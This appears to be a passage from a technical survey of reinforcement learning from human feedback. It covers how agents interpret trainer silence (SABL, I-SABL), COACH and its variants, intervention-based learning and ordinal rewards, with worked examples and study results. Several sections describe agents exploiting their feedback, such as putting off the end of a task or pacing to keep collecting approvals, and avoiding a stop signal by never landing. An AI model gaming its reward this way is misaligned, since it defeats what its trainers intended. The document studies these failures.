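Suppose a rat appears, the dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. The dog has no earlier experience with this rat, so each of the four directions has a probability of 0.25 of being the right one. Let ε be 0.05. For a reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of silence is

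0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 if left is correct

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 if left is incorrect

By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is correct becomes

(0.25 × 0.14)/(0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05

The other three directions rise to about 0.32 each, so the dog will try one of them next time. With the two μ values swapped, as for a punishment-focused trainer, the same silence has the opposite effect:

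| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Belief in left before | Belief in left after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

In this model, the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. The probability of silence after a correct action minus its probability after an incorrect one is (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). As long as the trainer is right more often than wrong, silence is evidence that the action was correct when μ⁺ is larger and that it was incorrect when μ⁻ is larger. When the two are equal, silence carries no information, however often the trainer responds.

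The four labels are therefore also cruder than the model. A trainer who ignores 10% of correct actions and 40% of incorrect ones counts as balanced, since both figures are below one half. But one silence from this trainer lowers the belief in left from 0.25 to 0.09.

Unlike silence, an explicit response means the same thing under every strategy. Both entries in the row for approval contain the factor 1 − μ⁺, which cancels. An approval therefore always favours the action by a ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 to 1 here. One approval raises the belief in left to 0.86, and one disapproval lowers it to 0.02.

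*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same reasoning more widely, arguing that when people can choose between several kinds of feedback, their choice is itself evidence about what they want. Someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it, which suggests that switching it off was the more appropriate response. Doing nothing can be treated as another option, provided the person was in a position to choose it.

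### Learning with a known strategy: SABL

In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turned the model into a learning algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). The designer supplies ε, μ⁺ and μ⁻. For each state, the agent starts with equal belief in every action and then repeats four steps:

1. Take the action it believes is most likely to be correct.
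2. Record the trainer's last response to that action, or silence if there was none.
3. For each possible action, multiply the belief that it is the target by the probability of that response if it were.
4. Rescale the beliefs so that they sum to 1.

If the designer sets μ⁺ equal to μ⁻, SABL ignores silence. It then does the same as Advise when each state has one right action and C = 1 − ε, except that SABL counts only the last press. If the two values differ, SABL treats silence as evidence. For the reward-focused trainer above, five silences count against an action about as much as three disapprovals.

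The designer rarely knows the trainer's strategy in advance, though, and a wrong setting can be worse than none. If the agent expects a punishment-focused trainer and gets a reward-focused one, it will treat silence as approval when the trainer means that the action was wrong.

### Inferring the strategy: I-SABL

Inferring SABL (I-SABL) learns the trainer's strategy during training. Suppose explicit responses have already shown which way the dog should run for five of the twelve rats. The agent can count how often the trainer stayed silent after correct runs and after incorrect ones for those five, and use those counts to interpret silences about the other seven.

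The agent needs the target policy to estimate the trainer's strategy, and the strategy to estimate the policy. I-SABL handles this with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two such estimates. It starts with a random guess at the policy and treats all combinations of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then weights each combination by how well it would explain the trainer's responses if the guess were right, uses the weighted combinations to pick a new policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The agent runs this procedure on its whole history after every action.

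For each state, the new policy takes the action with the highest score:

score = α(approvals − disapprovals) + β(silences)

Dividing both coefficients by the same constant, which doesn't affect the choice, makes α equal to ln((1 − ε)/ε). β is then the average, over the combinations of μ⁺ and μ⁻, of

ln( ((1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻) / (εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻) )

with more weight on combinations that explain the trainer's responses well. With ε = 0.05, α is 2.94. If the agent were certain that it had the reward-focused trainer from the earlier example, β would be −1.82, and for the punishment-focused one it would be +1.82. Take a dog that has run left three times and got no response, and has run up twice, getting one approval and one silence:

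| Inferred strategy | β | Score for left | Score for up | Score for down or right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | −1.82 | −5.45 | 1.13 | 0 | up |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | up |
| Punishment-focused | +1.82 | 5.45 | 4.76 | 0 | left |

β is a number for silence, so I-SABL may look like a numeric encoding with a better choice of zero. As with the label counts in Advise, however, the numbers measure belief in an action and never enter a return. The agent also learns the sign of β from the trainer, whereas M+0 gives silence the same value for everybody. And because the score is a sum, a β of 0 leaves it unchanged, while a 0 in M+0's average dilutes the approvals. A silence can never count for more than a press, since β can't exceed α in size.

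I-SABL still needs some explicit responses to learn what a trainer's silence means. If a trainer never responds, the agent can't tell whether the trainer is punishment-focused and the dog is always right, or the trainer is reward-focused and the dog is always wrong.

### Tests with volunteers

The first volunteer study compared SABL with M−0 and M+0, and the second compared I-SABL with SABL. Participants trained several dogs, each controlled by a different algorithm, and the order was random. The table gives the share of sessions in which the dog learned the correct direction for all twelve rats:

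| Study | Algorithm | Learned the full behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First | SABL | 53% |
| | M−0 | 17% |
| | M+0 | 19% |
| Second | I-SABL | 50% |
| | SABL | 23% |

Both advantages were statistically significant. SABL also needed fewer actions than the two numeric learners to get 75% and 100% of the rats right. I-SABL was about as fast as SABL up to 75% and faster only between 75% and 100%. This is expected, because I-SABL has to learn something about the task before it can infer the trainer's strategy.

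In both studies SABL ran with μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal to 0.1, so it ignored silence just as M−0 did. The gap between 53% and 17% in the first result must therefore come from something else. It may come from how repeated presses were handled, because SABL counted only the last response to each action while M−0 and M+0 added them up. Another possible cause is that M−0 averages its evidence and SABL accumulates it. If all four directions have had one disapproval, a second disapproval for left leaves left's average in M−0 at −1, still tied with the others, and an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order could go on running left indefinitely. In SABL the second disapproval lowers left further. The study did not separate these explanations. It supports treating responses as evidence about a target policy, but it doesn't show whether interpreting silence helps.

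The evidence on silence comes from the second study, where SABL and I-SABL used the same model but only I-SABL inferred the trainer's strategy. SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of dog trainers, who gave explicit feedback less often and so left SABL, which ignores silence, with less to learn from. They expect that M−0 and M+0 would also have done worse, but the second study did not include them, so no test with people compares I-SABL directly with a numeric encoding.

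There are other reasons for caution. The results cover only sessions that the user ended by declaring the training finished. In the first study, 71 of 126 people finished at least one session, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. If the others mostly gave up on dogs that were learning badly, leaving them out made the weakest algorithms look better than they were, but people also abandon online studies for reasons unrelated to the dog. M−0 is also a simple stand-in for TAMER that cannot spread credit over recent actions or generalise from one state to another, and the dog's task takes only a single step. Finally, the second study's population suited I-SABL unusually well. On Mechanical Turk, where 86% of sessions were balanced, I-SABL would have had fewer silences to interpret.

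### A simulated grid world

Loftin and colleagues tested longer tasks with simulated trainers. The agent moved around a grid of 15 by 15 squares with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle, each of which it might or might not have to avoid. This gave 48 × 4 = 192 possible target policies. An action counted as correct if the target policy would have taken it, so a response to one step gave the agent information about all 192 policies. I-SABL allowed for three strategies, with μ values of 0.1 and 0.9 as in the example above, and kept a belief in every combination of strategy and policy.

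The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed before the intended policy became the most likely one. The number of explicit responses it received in that time is in brackets.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 67 (60) | 66 (58) |
| Reward-focused | 69 (54) | 153 (71) | 65 (51) | failed in most runs |
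| Punishment-focused | 76 (15) | 191 (37) | failed in most runs | 51 (11) |

Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower when the trainer was reward-focused or punishment-focused. Assuming the opposite strategy usually prevented learning altogether. A designer who doesn't know the strategy should therefore ignore silence or infer its meaning rather than guess. I-SABL, which infers the meaning, was about as fast as SABL with the correct setting for two of the trainers, and somewhat slower for the punishment-focused one.

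The punishment-focused trainer needed to give far less feedback than the others. As the agent improved, it made fewer mistakes and so received less feedback, but it treated each silence as confirmation that it was acting correctly. People rarely taught this way in the dog-and-rat game, though it was the second most common strategy in Peng and colleagues' simulated home.

In another set of simulations, with tasks like the dog's, I-SABL outperformed SABL by a wider margin as the difference between the trainer's μ⁺ and μ⁻ grew, and the two did about equally well when the values were equal. All these simulated trainers responded according to the same model that the algorithms used to interpret their responses. The simulations therefore show that the inference works when the model is correct, but not how often people fit the model.

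### When the trainer has stopped teaching

The model assumes that a silent trainer saw the action, judged it and chose not to respond. Some lapses in attention do little harm. If a reward-focused trainer misses half of the dog's runs at random, μ⁺ rises to 0.55 and μ⁻ to 0.95, and one silence lowers the belief in an action from 0.25 to 0.17 instead of 0.05. I-SABL can learn these values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ like any others.

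A trainer who walks away is a more serious problem. Suppose the dog has received three approvals for running up when a rat appears at the top, and SABL has the correct setting for this reward-focused trainer. The approvals favour up over each other direction by 19³, or 6,859 to 1. Each silence divides these odds by about 6, so after five unanswered runs the dog prefers some other direction. With a new rat every two seconds at one of twelve points, five rats appear at the top in about two minutes. M−0 would have kept everything it had learned. I-SABL would revise its estimate of μ⁺ when silence followed actions it had already learned were right, but it would adapt slowly because it fits a single pair of values to the whole session.

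Trainers do go quiet once an agent has learned. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that trainers of TAMER agents gave more feedback early in training and much less later. In Peng and colleagues' study, explicit feedback fell in 70% of the tasks that workers repeated. Most changes of strategy were to the inactive one. In nine out of ten switches to it from a punishment-focused strategy, the dog had already learned the command, and the researchers think the trainers were now testing the dog. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which classifies how people teach robots, counts holding back as a teaching decision that can foster independence or check what the robot has learned. A trainer who is testing an agent wants to see what it does unaided, so silence after any one action may not express a judgement yet.

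Other trainers change how they use silence. Loftin and colleagues classified the two halves of each session separately. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions kept the same strategy throughout, and 6.9% (10 of 144) moved from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because trainers began to single out the remaining mistakes once the dog was mostly right. Comparing halves will miss gradual changes. One participant described rewarding every correct run at first and only a random selection later, while ignoring mistakes all along. This person's silence clearly meant "wrong" at first and later became closer to neutral, although the session could count as reward-focused throughout. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses a later version of SABL in which the probability of each response, including silence, depends on the action's advantage.

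Late feedback does more harm when the agent also learns from silence. If a reward-focused trainer presses the key just after the next rat has appeared, the agent records silence for the correct run and approval for whatever the dog is doing now. A learner that ignores silence makes only the second error. Loftin and colleagues' model does not allow for delay, and they suggest spreading feedback over a longer window, as TAMER does. Rapid presses can also cause problems. Peng and colleagues' trainers had the least success with a dog that took small, fast steps, completing 78% of tasks compared with 91% to 93% in the other conditions, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a second punishment often arrived after the dog had planned a new action but before it carried out the plan, so the dog dropped that action.

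Telling people what silence will mean may not solve the problem. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave less useful feedback when told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. Another option is to require a response to every action. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), did this with 36 people who scored a robot's attempts at a card game from 1 to 10. This removed the problem of silence, but people gave credit for different kinds of partial success, and models trained on some of these reasonable strategies learned significantly better than models trained on others. Compulsory scoring also requires an agent that can wait for an answer.

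### Silence as missing data

Statisticians know the general form of this problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) distinguishes *ignorable* missing data, which other recorded information can fully explain, from *nonignorable* missing data, which depends on the missing value itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs with Rewards Missing Not at Random* (2026) gives an example from advertising. People making expensive purchases often click an ad on a phone but pay on a computer, so the sale isn't recorded, while cases where nobody bought anything stay in the data. A system trained on this data undervalues its best results.

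A reward-focused trainer produces the reverse bias, because the missing responses are mostly disapprovals. If the same trainer as before (ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9) watches 1,000 incorrect runs, it recognises 950 as incorrect and disapproves of 95 of them. It mistakes the other 50 for correct runs and approves of 45. The remaining 860 runs get no response. An agent that skips silence averages the 95 disapprovals and 45 approvals and gets −0.36. If the trainer had responded to every run, the average would have been −0.9.

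Nearly a third of the visible responses to these incorrect runs are approvals, although the trainer misjudges only one run in twenty. Under M−0, if the first response to a wrong direction is a mistaken approval, the dog will keep running that way until the trainer disapproves, which this trainer does for fewer than one wrong run in ten. Ignoring silence therefore wastes information and can also leave the agent with feedback that is wrong more often than the trainer is. An agent that expects errors at the trainer's true rate will then trust a mistaken approval too much.

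Even so, ignoring silence remains common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method with simulated people who sometimes skip questions at random. In the benchmark it adapts, a simulated teacher could instead decline to choose between two clips because they were poor or uninformative. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learns from users' reactions to its work but not from their silence. Ignoring silence is defensible when a system can't tell whether the user has seen the answer, a problem that also arises when chatbot users leave no rating.

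### Silence while a robot works

The question also arises in robotics when a person supervises a robot and steps in only when something goes wrong, so that most of the data comes from moments when nobody intervened. This resembles a punishment-focused strategy, and some earlier methods treated the robot's actions in those moments as correct and copied them. *MILE* (2025) instead models how people decide to intervene and uses that model to infer which actions they would prefer. This improved learning in simulation, especially when there was little data.

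Other methods turn feedback into numbers. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), agents receive −1 when the supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise, so an agent does best by never being stopped. If the supervisor stops every action that departs from the target policy, only the target policy avoids being stopped. But if the supervisor steps in only to prevent one kind of accident, many policies avoid being stopped, and some of them are useless. In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land, and the supervisor stopped it only when it came down too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground.

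The agent hadn't misread any single silence, since staying in the air was acceptable to this supervisor at every moment. It lacked any information about what the supervisor wanted beyond safety. Pronovost and colleagues supply this with a *prior policy*, an imperfect policy the robot already has, for example from imitating people. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), minimises

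interventions + ω × departure from the prior policy

where ω is a small positive weight. When ω is close to 0, the agent first rules out behaviour that would get it stopped and then stays as close as it can to what it was already doing. With this rule the spacecraft learned to land.

RIFT outperformed the method that only avoids interventions across several simulated tasks. Its lead was largest when the interventions gave little information and the prior policy was good, and it also handled delayed stops better. The researchers also built a prior policy from the intervention signal alone, which succeeded nearly half the time. They correctly predicted that RIFT could not improve on that policy, because it contained no information beyond what the interventions already provided. The supervisors in these experiments were all programs, so the results don't show when people choose to step in.

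*Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real interventions in robot manipulation and finds that people stepped in when the robot's progress stalled. If this holds more generally, a supervisor's silence indicates that the robot still seems to be making progress, which is weaker evidence than approval of its latest movement. The paper's learning method treats an intervention as an exploration bonus and keeps the bonus from spreading to states where nobody intervened. The bonus's influence fades as interventions become rarer, and the robot goes back to learning from the task's own reward.

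## Allowing for feedback that depends on how well the agent is doing

TAMER, Advise and SABL assume that a trainer's response depends only on the action and the state. But trainers often judge a learner against its own past performance. Someone teaching a puppy to cross a garden may praise a clumsy detour in the first week, ignore the same detour in the third, and scold it in the sixth, when the puppy knows a better way.

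Fixed rewards and fixed labels both cause errors when the trainer's standards change. With a stored reward of +1, the agent still values the detour after the trainer has stopped wanting it. Early "right" labels cancel later disapprovals, as with the rat that learns to pull a chain. TAMER recovers sooner because it gives recent responses more weight, but until then it averages judgements that the trainer made by different standards.

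Earlier studies had found that trainers give less approval as an agent improves, but tiredness would have the same effect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for a change from praise to disapproval, which tiredness would not explain.

### One step, three histories

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

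Each trainer watched three rounds and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. The dog ignored the ratings. It was bad, alright or good for two rounds, and then behaved like an alright dog in the third. The researchers compared ratings of the first step in that last round, which was the same for everyone:

| Condition | First two rounds | Third round | Mean rating | Median rating |
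|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | alright | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | good | alright | −10.8 | −18 |

Most trainers who had seen the dog do worse approved of the same step, while most of the others disapproved. Ratings in the improving condition differed significantly from those in each of the other two. But its mean of 9.8 is well below the median, so some trainers must have disapproved strongly even of the improved dog. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

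The experiment is good evidence that a learner's history affects how people judge it, but weaker evidence for any particular formula. If people rated only the change in behaviour, the steady dog should have scored about zero and the degrading dog lowest. But the steady dog had the lowest average, though the difference between the two was not significant. Trainers may have been comparing the dog both with its own past and with the route they wanted.

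### Why the advantage fits

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of this kind of feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows that policy from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

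Suppose a dog at a garden gate can take a long path round the flower beds or a narrow path between them. The long path is worth 6 to the trainer. The narrow path is worth 10 if the dog stays on it, but only 2 if the dog is a beginner and tramples the flowers. The trainer first encourages the long path, then starts the dog on the narrow path until it can walk there safely, and finally returns it to the gate.

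| Stage | Chance of long path | Value of narrow path | Average, V | Advantage of long path | Advantage of narrow path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Long path is a habit | 0.95 | 2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −3.8 |
| Dog can now walk the narrow path | 0.95 | 10 | 6.2 | −0.2 | +3.8 |
| Narrow path is a habit | 0.05 | 10 | 9.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 |

The long path is worth 6 throughout, but the dog gets praise for taking it at first, almost nothing once it is a habit, and strong disapproval when it goes back to that path at the end.

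With only two actions, this reversal requires the value of one of them to change. If both values stay fixed, the better action never has a negative advantage, however often the dog chooses it. With three actions, the reversal can happen even if the values stay fixed, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' example. If the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 when it nearly always takes the best.

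Professional animal trainers deliberately teach this way. They reduce praise as a behaviour becomes established, respond more strongly to bigger changes, and reward a rough version of a behaviour before insisting on a better one. The people in Ho and colleagues' experiments only partly followed this pattern, because they still approved of correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour, when the advantage would have been zero.

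### COACH, step by step

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) builds on standard actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the human trainer.

The policy has adjustable parameters θ and gives each action a probability π(a|s). The gradient of log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. At each time step, the agent does the following:

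1. It chooses an action at random according to the policy's probabilities.
2. It finds the gradient g for the action it took d steps ago, where d allows for the trainer's reaction time.
3. It updates a running record of recent gradients, the *eligibility trace*: e ← λe + g.
4. It adds up any feedback f that has just arrived and changes the policy: θ ← θ + αfe.

Approval makes recent actions more likely, disapproval makes them less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. The trace lets one press affect several actions, with less credit for older ones. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the credit fades.

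The size of each change also depends on how settled the policy is. In the earlier example, one approval raised an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.52. With the same step size, one approval would raise a probability of 0.95 only to 0.9505. A trainer who keeps praising a mastered action therefore changes the policy very little.

### What the convergence result requires

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action equals

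Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any amount that doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting the same amount from every action's feedback has no effect on average, because the probabilities sum to 1 and can't all rise together. The advantage meets this condition, with V(s) as the amount subtracted.

The feedback can be noisy as long as it is right on average, but the trainer has to judge each action against the agent's actual policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require looking inside the learner, and people can only estimate the policy from what they see. The result also assumes that the agent chooses its actions at random from the policy and that the updates give each state the correct weight.

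Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH gives feedback at the tenth step the same weight as feedback at the first, although a discounted objective gives later steps less weight. If trainers respond with plain rewards, COACH can settle on a policy that is best without discounting but not at the intended discount factor γ. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback: a reward for each step, a 1 or 0 showing whether the action matches the target policy, and the advantage.

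The trace also brings back a danger from adding up approval. Without the delay, the total change due to one action's gradient g is

αg × (f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …)

where f₀ is the feedback for that action and f₁, f₂ and so on are the responses to later ones. This is the return formula with λ in place of γ. When feedback equals the advantage, the later terms average zero, because an agent that follows its current policy is on average no better than itself. But if the trainer gives +1 for every correct action, the later terms add up, and a long trace can reward an agent for putting off the end of the task.

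E-COACH has the same weakness. In the proof for 1-or-0 feedback, Shah and colleagues add up approvals over an endless sequence of steps, so always matching the target policy earns the most. If approval stops at the goal, the earlier corridor robot could still earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching it.

### Three algorithms, three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, and a simplified TAMER on a grid of eight by five squares. The agent had to get from one corner to another without stepping on the six squares directly between them. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

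- *Task feedback* was +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 elsewhere.
- *Action feedback* also gave +1 whenever the agent's choice matched the best policy.
- *Improvement feedback* was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
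| Action | failed, because it avoided ending the task | best by a small margin | learned well |
| Improvement | slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 rounds | very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, and COACH was the only one to learn from all three kinds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depends critically on whether the trainer's feedback matches the algorithm's assumptions, and they suggest research on agents that infer which kind of feedback they are getting.

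The result for improvement feedback favours COACH more than feedback from a human trainer would, because the program giving the feedback knew the agent's exact policy. The version of TAMER also differed from the original in its update rule, which added each response to a running total.

### Training a robot with three buttons

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the authors trained it with a games controller whose buttons gave +1, −1 and +4. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. Two of these were following the ball, and backing away from it when close but approaching it from a distance.

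Two of the behaviours built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder by itself. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the credit. The ordinary buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves the credit in about half a second.

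TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not these two, and it tended to forget earlier behaviours while learning new ones. The researchers deliberately reproduced one such failure. They used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

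The single reward was smaller than TAMER's prediction, so it lowered the prediction. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 2.0 for staying and 1.9 for moving forward. With a step size of 0.2, a reward of +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.0 + 0.2 × (1 − 2.0) = 1.8, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. COACH would have made staying more likely, because any positive response strengthens the recent action.

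This failure depends on the strength of the feedback as well as on the trainer's changing standards. If every approval counts as 1 and TAMER stores its predictions in a table, no prediction can rise above 1, so approval can never lower a prediction. The demonstrations involved only one trainer, who knew how the algorithm worked, and MacGlashan and colleagues present them as qualitative results.

### Deep COACH

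In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. They first trained the image-processing layers on 10,000 pictures of Minecraft, so feedback had to adjust only two small layers. Their method, Deep COACH, also stores short stretches of play that end in a response from the trainer, and learns from each one repeatedly.

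Two of the authors used Deep COACH to teach an agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback responses. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on the patrol task it often stopped, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH, using the same image features, learned neither task reliably. The trainers responded to Deep COACH less often as it improved, and had almost stopped responding by the end of the patrol task.

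Reusing old feedback fits poorly with the idea behind COACH. Praise for the dog's long path meant "better than what you usually do", so it becomes misleading once the dog usually does better. Deep COACH adjusts stored examples for changes in how likely the agent is to choose the action, but it doesn't adjust the trainer's judgement, so early praise still counts as praise when the agent replays it.

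Deep COACH also always takes its most probable action, because random behaviour is hard for a trainer to judge. It keeps the action probabilities close to equal so that a few responses can change its behaviour. The trainer may therefore see the agent turn left every time, even though its policy gives left a probability of only 0.4. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires random choices, but they thought these would make the trainer's task too difficult.

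### Changing standards or mistakes

Some later work drops the idea that feedback depends on the agent's policy. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) uses Deep COACH's update but assumes that each action in each state has one correct label. It trains a classifier on a small set of reliable labels, then reverses later labels that strongly conflict with the classifier's predictions. The method learned three simulated tasks with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The teacher was a program that approved only of the best action throughout training. If the teacher were a person whose standards rose, the method could treat labels that reflect the new standard as errors and reverse them.

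*Pref-GUIDE* instead removes the effect of the trainer's changing standard by comparing ratings given close together in time. Suppose a trainer rates two moves 0.6 and 0.2 early on, and would rate the same moves 0.1 and −0.3 an hour later. Both ratings fall, but the first move is still rated 0.4 higher. The method compares all 45 pairs among ten consecutive ratings, spanning five seconds, and treats very small differences as ties. It then trains a reward model on the comparisons so the agent can keep learning after the trainer leaves.

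Comparing ratings within five-second windows worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three test games when the feedback came from the 15 evaluators with the highest scores on cognitive tests. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse in one game, but a version that combined their reward models by voting did best overall. Performance fell when the researchers compared ratings from the whole session instead, which supports the view that evaluators' standards drift. The method relies on a continuous rating scale, because a trainer with two buttons may press the same one throughout a window, leaving nothing to compare.

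### The sign and the moving zero

When a trainer has one button for approval and one for disapproval, COACH treats the feedback much like a category, even though it multiplies its update by a number. The number's sign determines whether the action becomes more or less frequent, and its size acts mainly as a step size, as in the earlier comparison of +1 and +17.

Labels in Advise and SABL mark an action as correct or incorrect, while feedback in COACH indicates whether an action is better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Positive feedback therefore doesn't mean that the action is correct, just as "warmer" in the children's game doesn't mean that the player has found the object. The trainer adjusts the point of comparison as the agent improves, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number for each level of skill.

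But a single button press gives only the sign of the advantage, and the convergence result also requires its size. Suppose a robot's camera can't tell an open doorway from a glass door, and two doorways in three are open. The robot goes forward half the time and stops half the time. Going forward has an advantage of +1 at an open doorway and −10 at a glass door, so its average advantage is (1 + 1 − 10)/3, or about −2.7, and the robot should learn to stop. With one press per action, the average feedback for going forward is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.3, so the robot learns to go forward. The trainer could press ten times after a crash, but would have to know that the robot confuses glass doors with open doorways.

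COACH leaves its policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, so it keeps what it has learned after the trainer walks away, unlike a SABL agent configured for a reward-focused trainer. But silence is still ambiguous, because the feedback is zero both when the agent has mastered the task and the trainer has nothing left to correct, and when the agent is making mistakes but the trainer has stopped watching.

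## Using more than two grades of approval

Pressing an approval button shows that the trainer liked an action, but not how much. A designer can instead offer grades such as "good" and "very good", or a scale from 1 to 10. Extra grades can help an agent choose between acceptable actions that would otherwise receive the same feedback. But trainers may apply the grades inconsistently, and the agent may interpret them in ways the trainer didn't intend.

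### Amount, order or confidence

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a long route or a shortcut. The trainer has called the long route "good" ten times and the shortcut "very good" once.

If a grade is a *quantity*, "very good" means more reward than "good". With "good" worth 1 and "very good" worth 2, the short cut has the higher average, so the robot takes it. As with "ok" and "good", the designer has to choose how far apart the two values are.

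If grades are only ranked, "very good" is above "good", but the distance between them is unspecified. The robot still takes the short cut, but it can't average the grades, because an average depends on those distances.

If a grade expresses *confidence*, both responses mean the action was right, but the trainer was more certain about the short cut. Advise can handle this by giving each grade its own probability C of being correct. If "good" is correct 70% of the time and "very good" 95% of the time, each "good" adds 0.85 to the robot's belief in an action and each "very good" adds 2.94. The ten "good" responses add up to about 8.5, so the robot takes the long way.

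The designer can word the buttons to influence whether the trainer's grades express confidence or quality. "Right" and "certainly right" indicate how confident the trainer is, while "good" and "very good" indicate how good the action is. Confidence is easier to check than quality, because the designer can count how often each grade is correct on actions with known answers.

### Learning from the order alone

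A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. In 2011, Weng defined a version with ordinal rewards. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) describe it in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* as giving each action a grade from an ordered list instead of a number. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) points out that such grades can't simply be added up because they have no distances between them. The agent therefore needs another measure of success.

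One option is the probability that an action earns a better grade than its rival, with a tie counting as half a win:

P(a beats b) = P(a's grade is higher) + ½ × P(the grades are equal)

Suppose the trainer's grades for the two routes are now mixed:

| Route | Bad | Ok | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Long way | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The short cut gets the higher grade with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the two tie with probability 0.17. With half the ties counted as wins, the short cut beats the long way with probability 0.46 + 0.085 = 0.545, so the robot takes it.

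An agent that averages numbers would also take the short cut if the three grades were worth −1, 0 and +1, but would take the long way if "bad" were worth −3. An agent that compares the grades by order would take the short cut in both cases.

#### Healthy, unchanged or dead

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a medical example to show the problem with numerical rewards. A treatment leaves each patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Assigning a number to each outcome determines how many cures make up for one death. With 1, 0 and −9, for instance, a treatment scores better than doing nothing if it cures more than nine patients for each one it kills.

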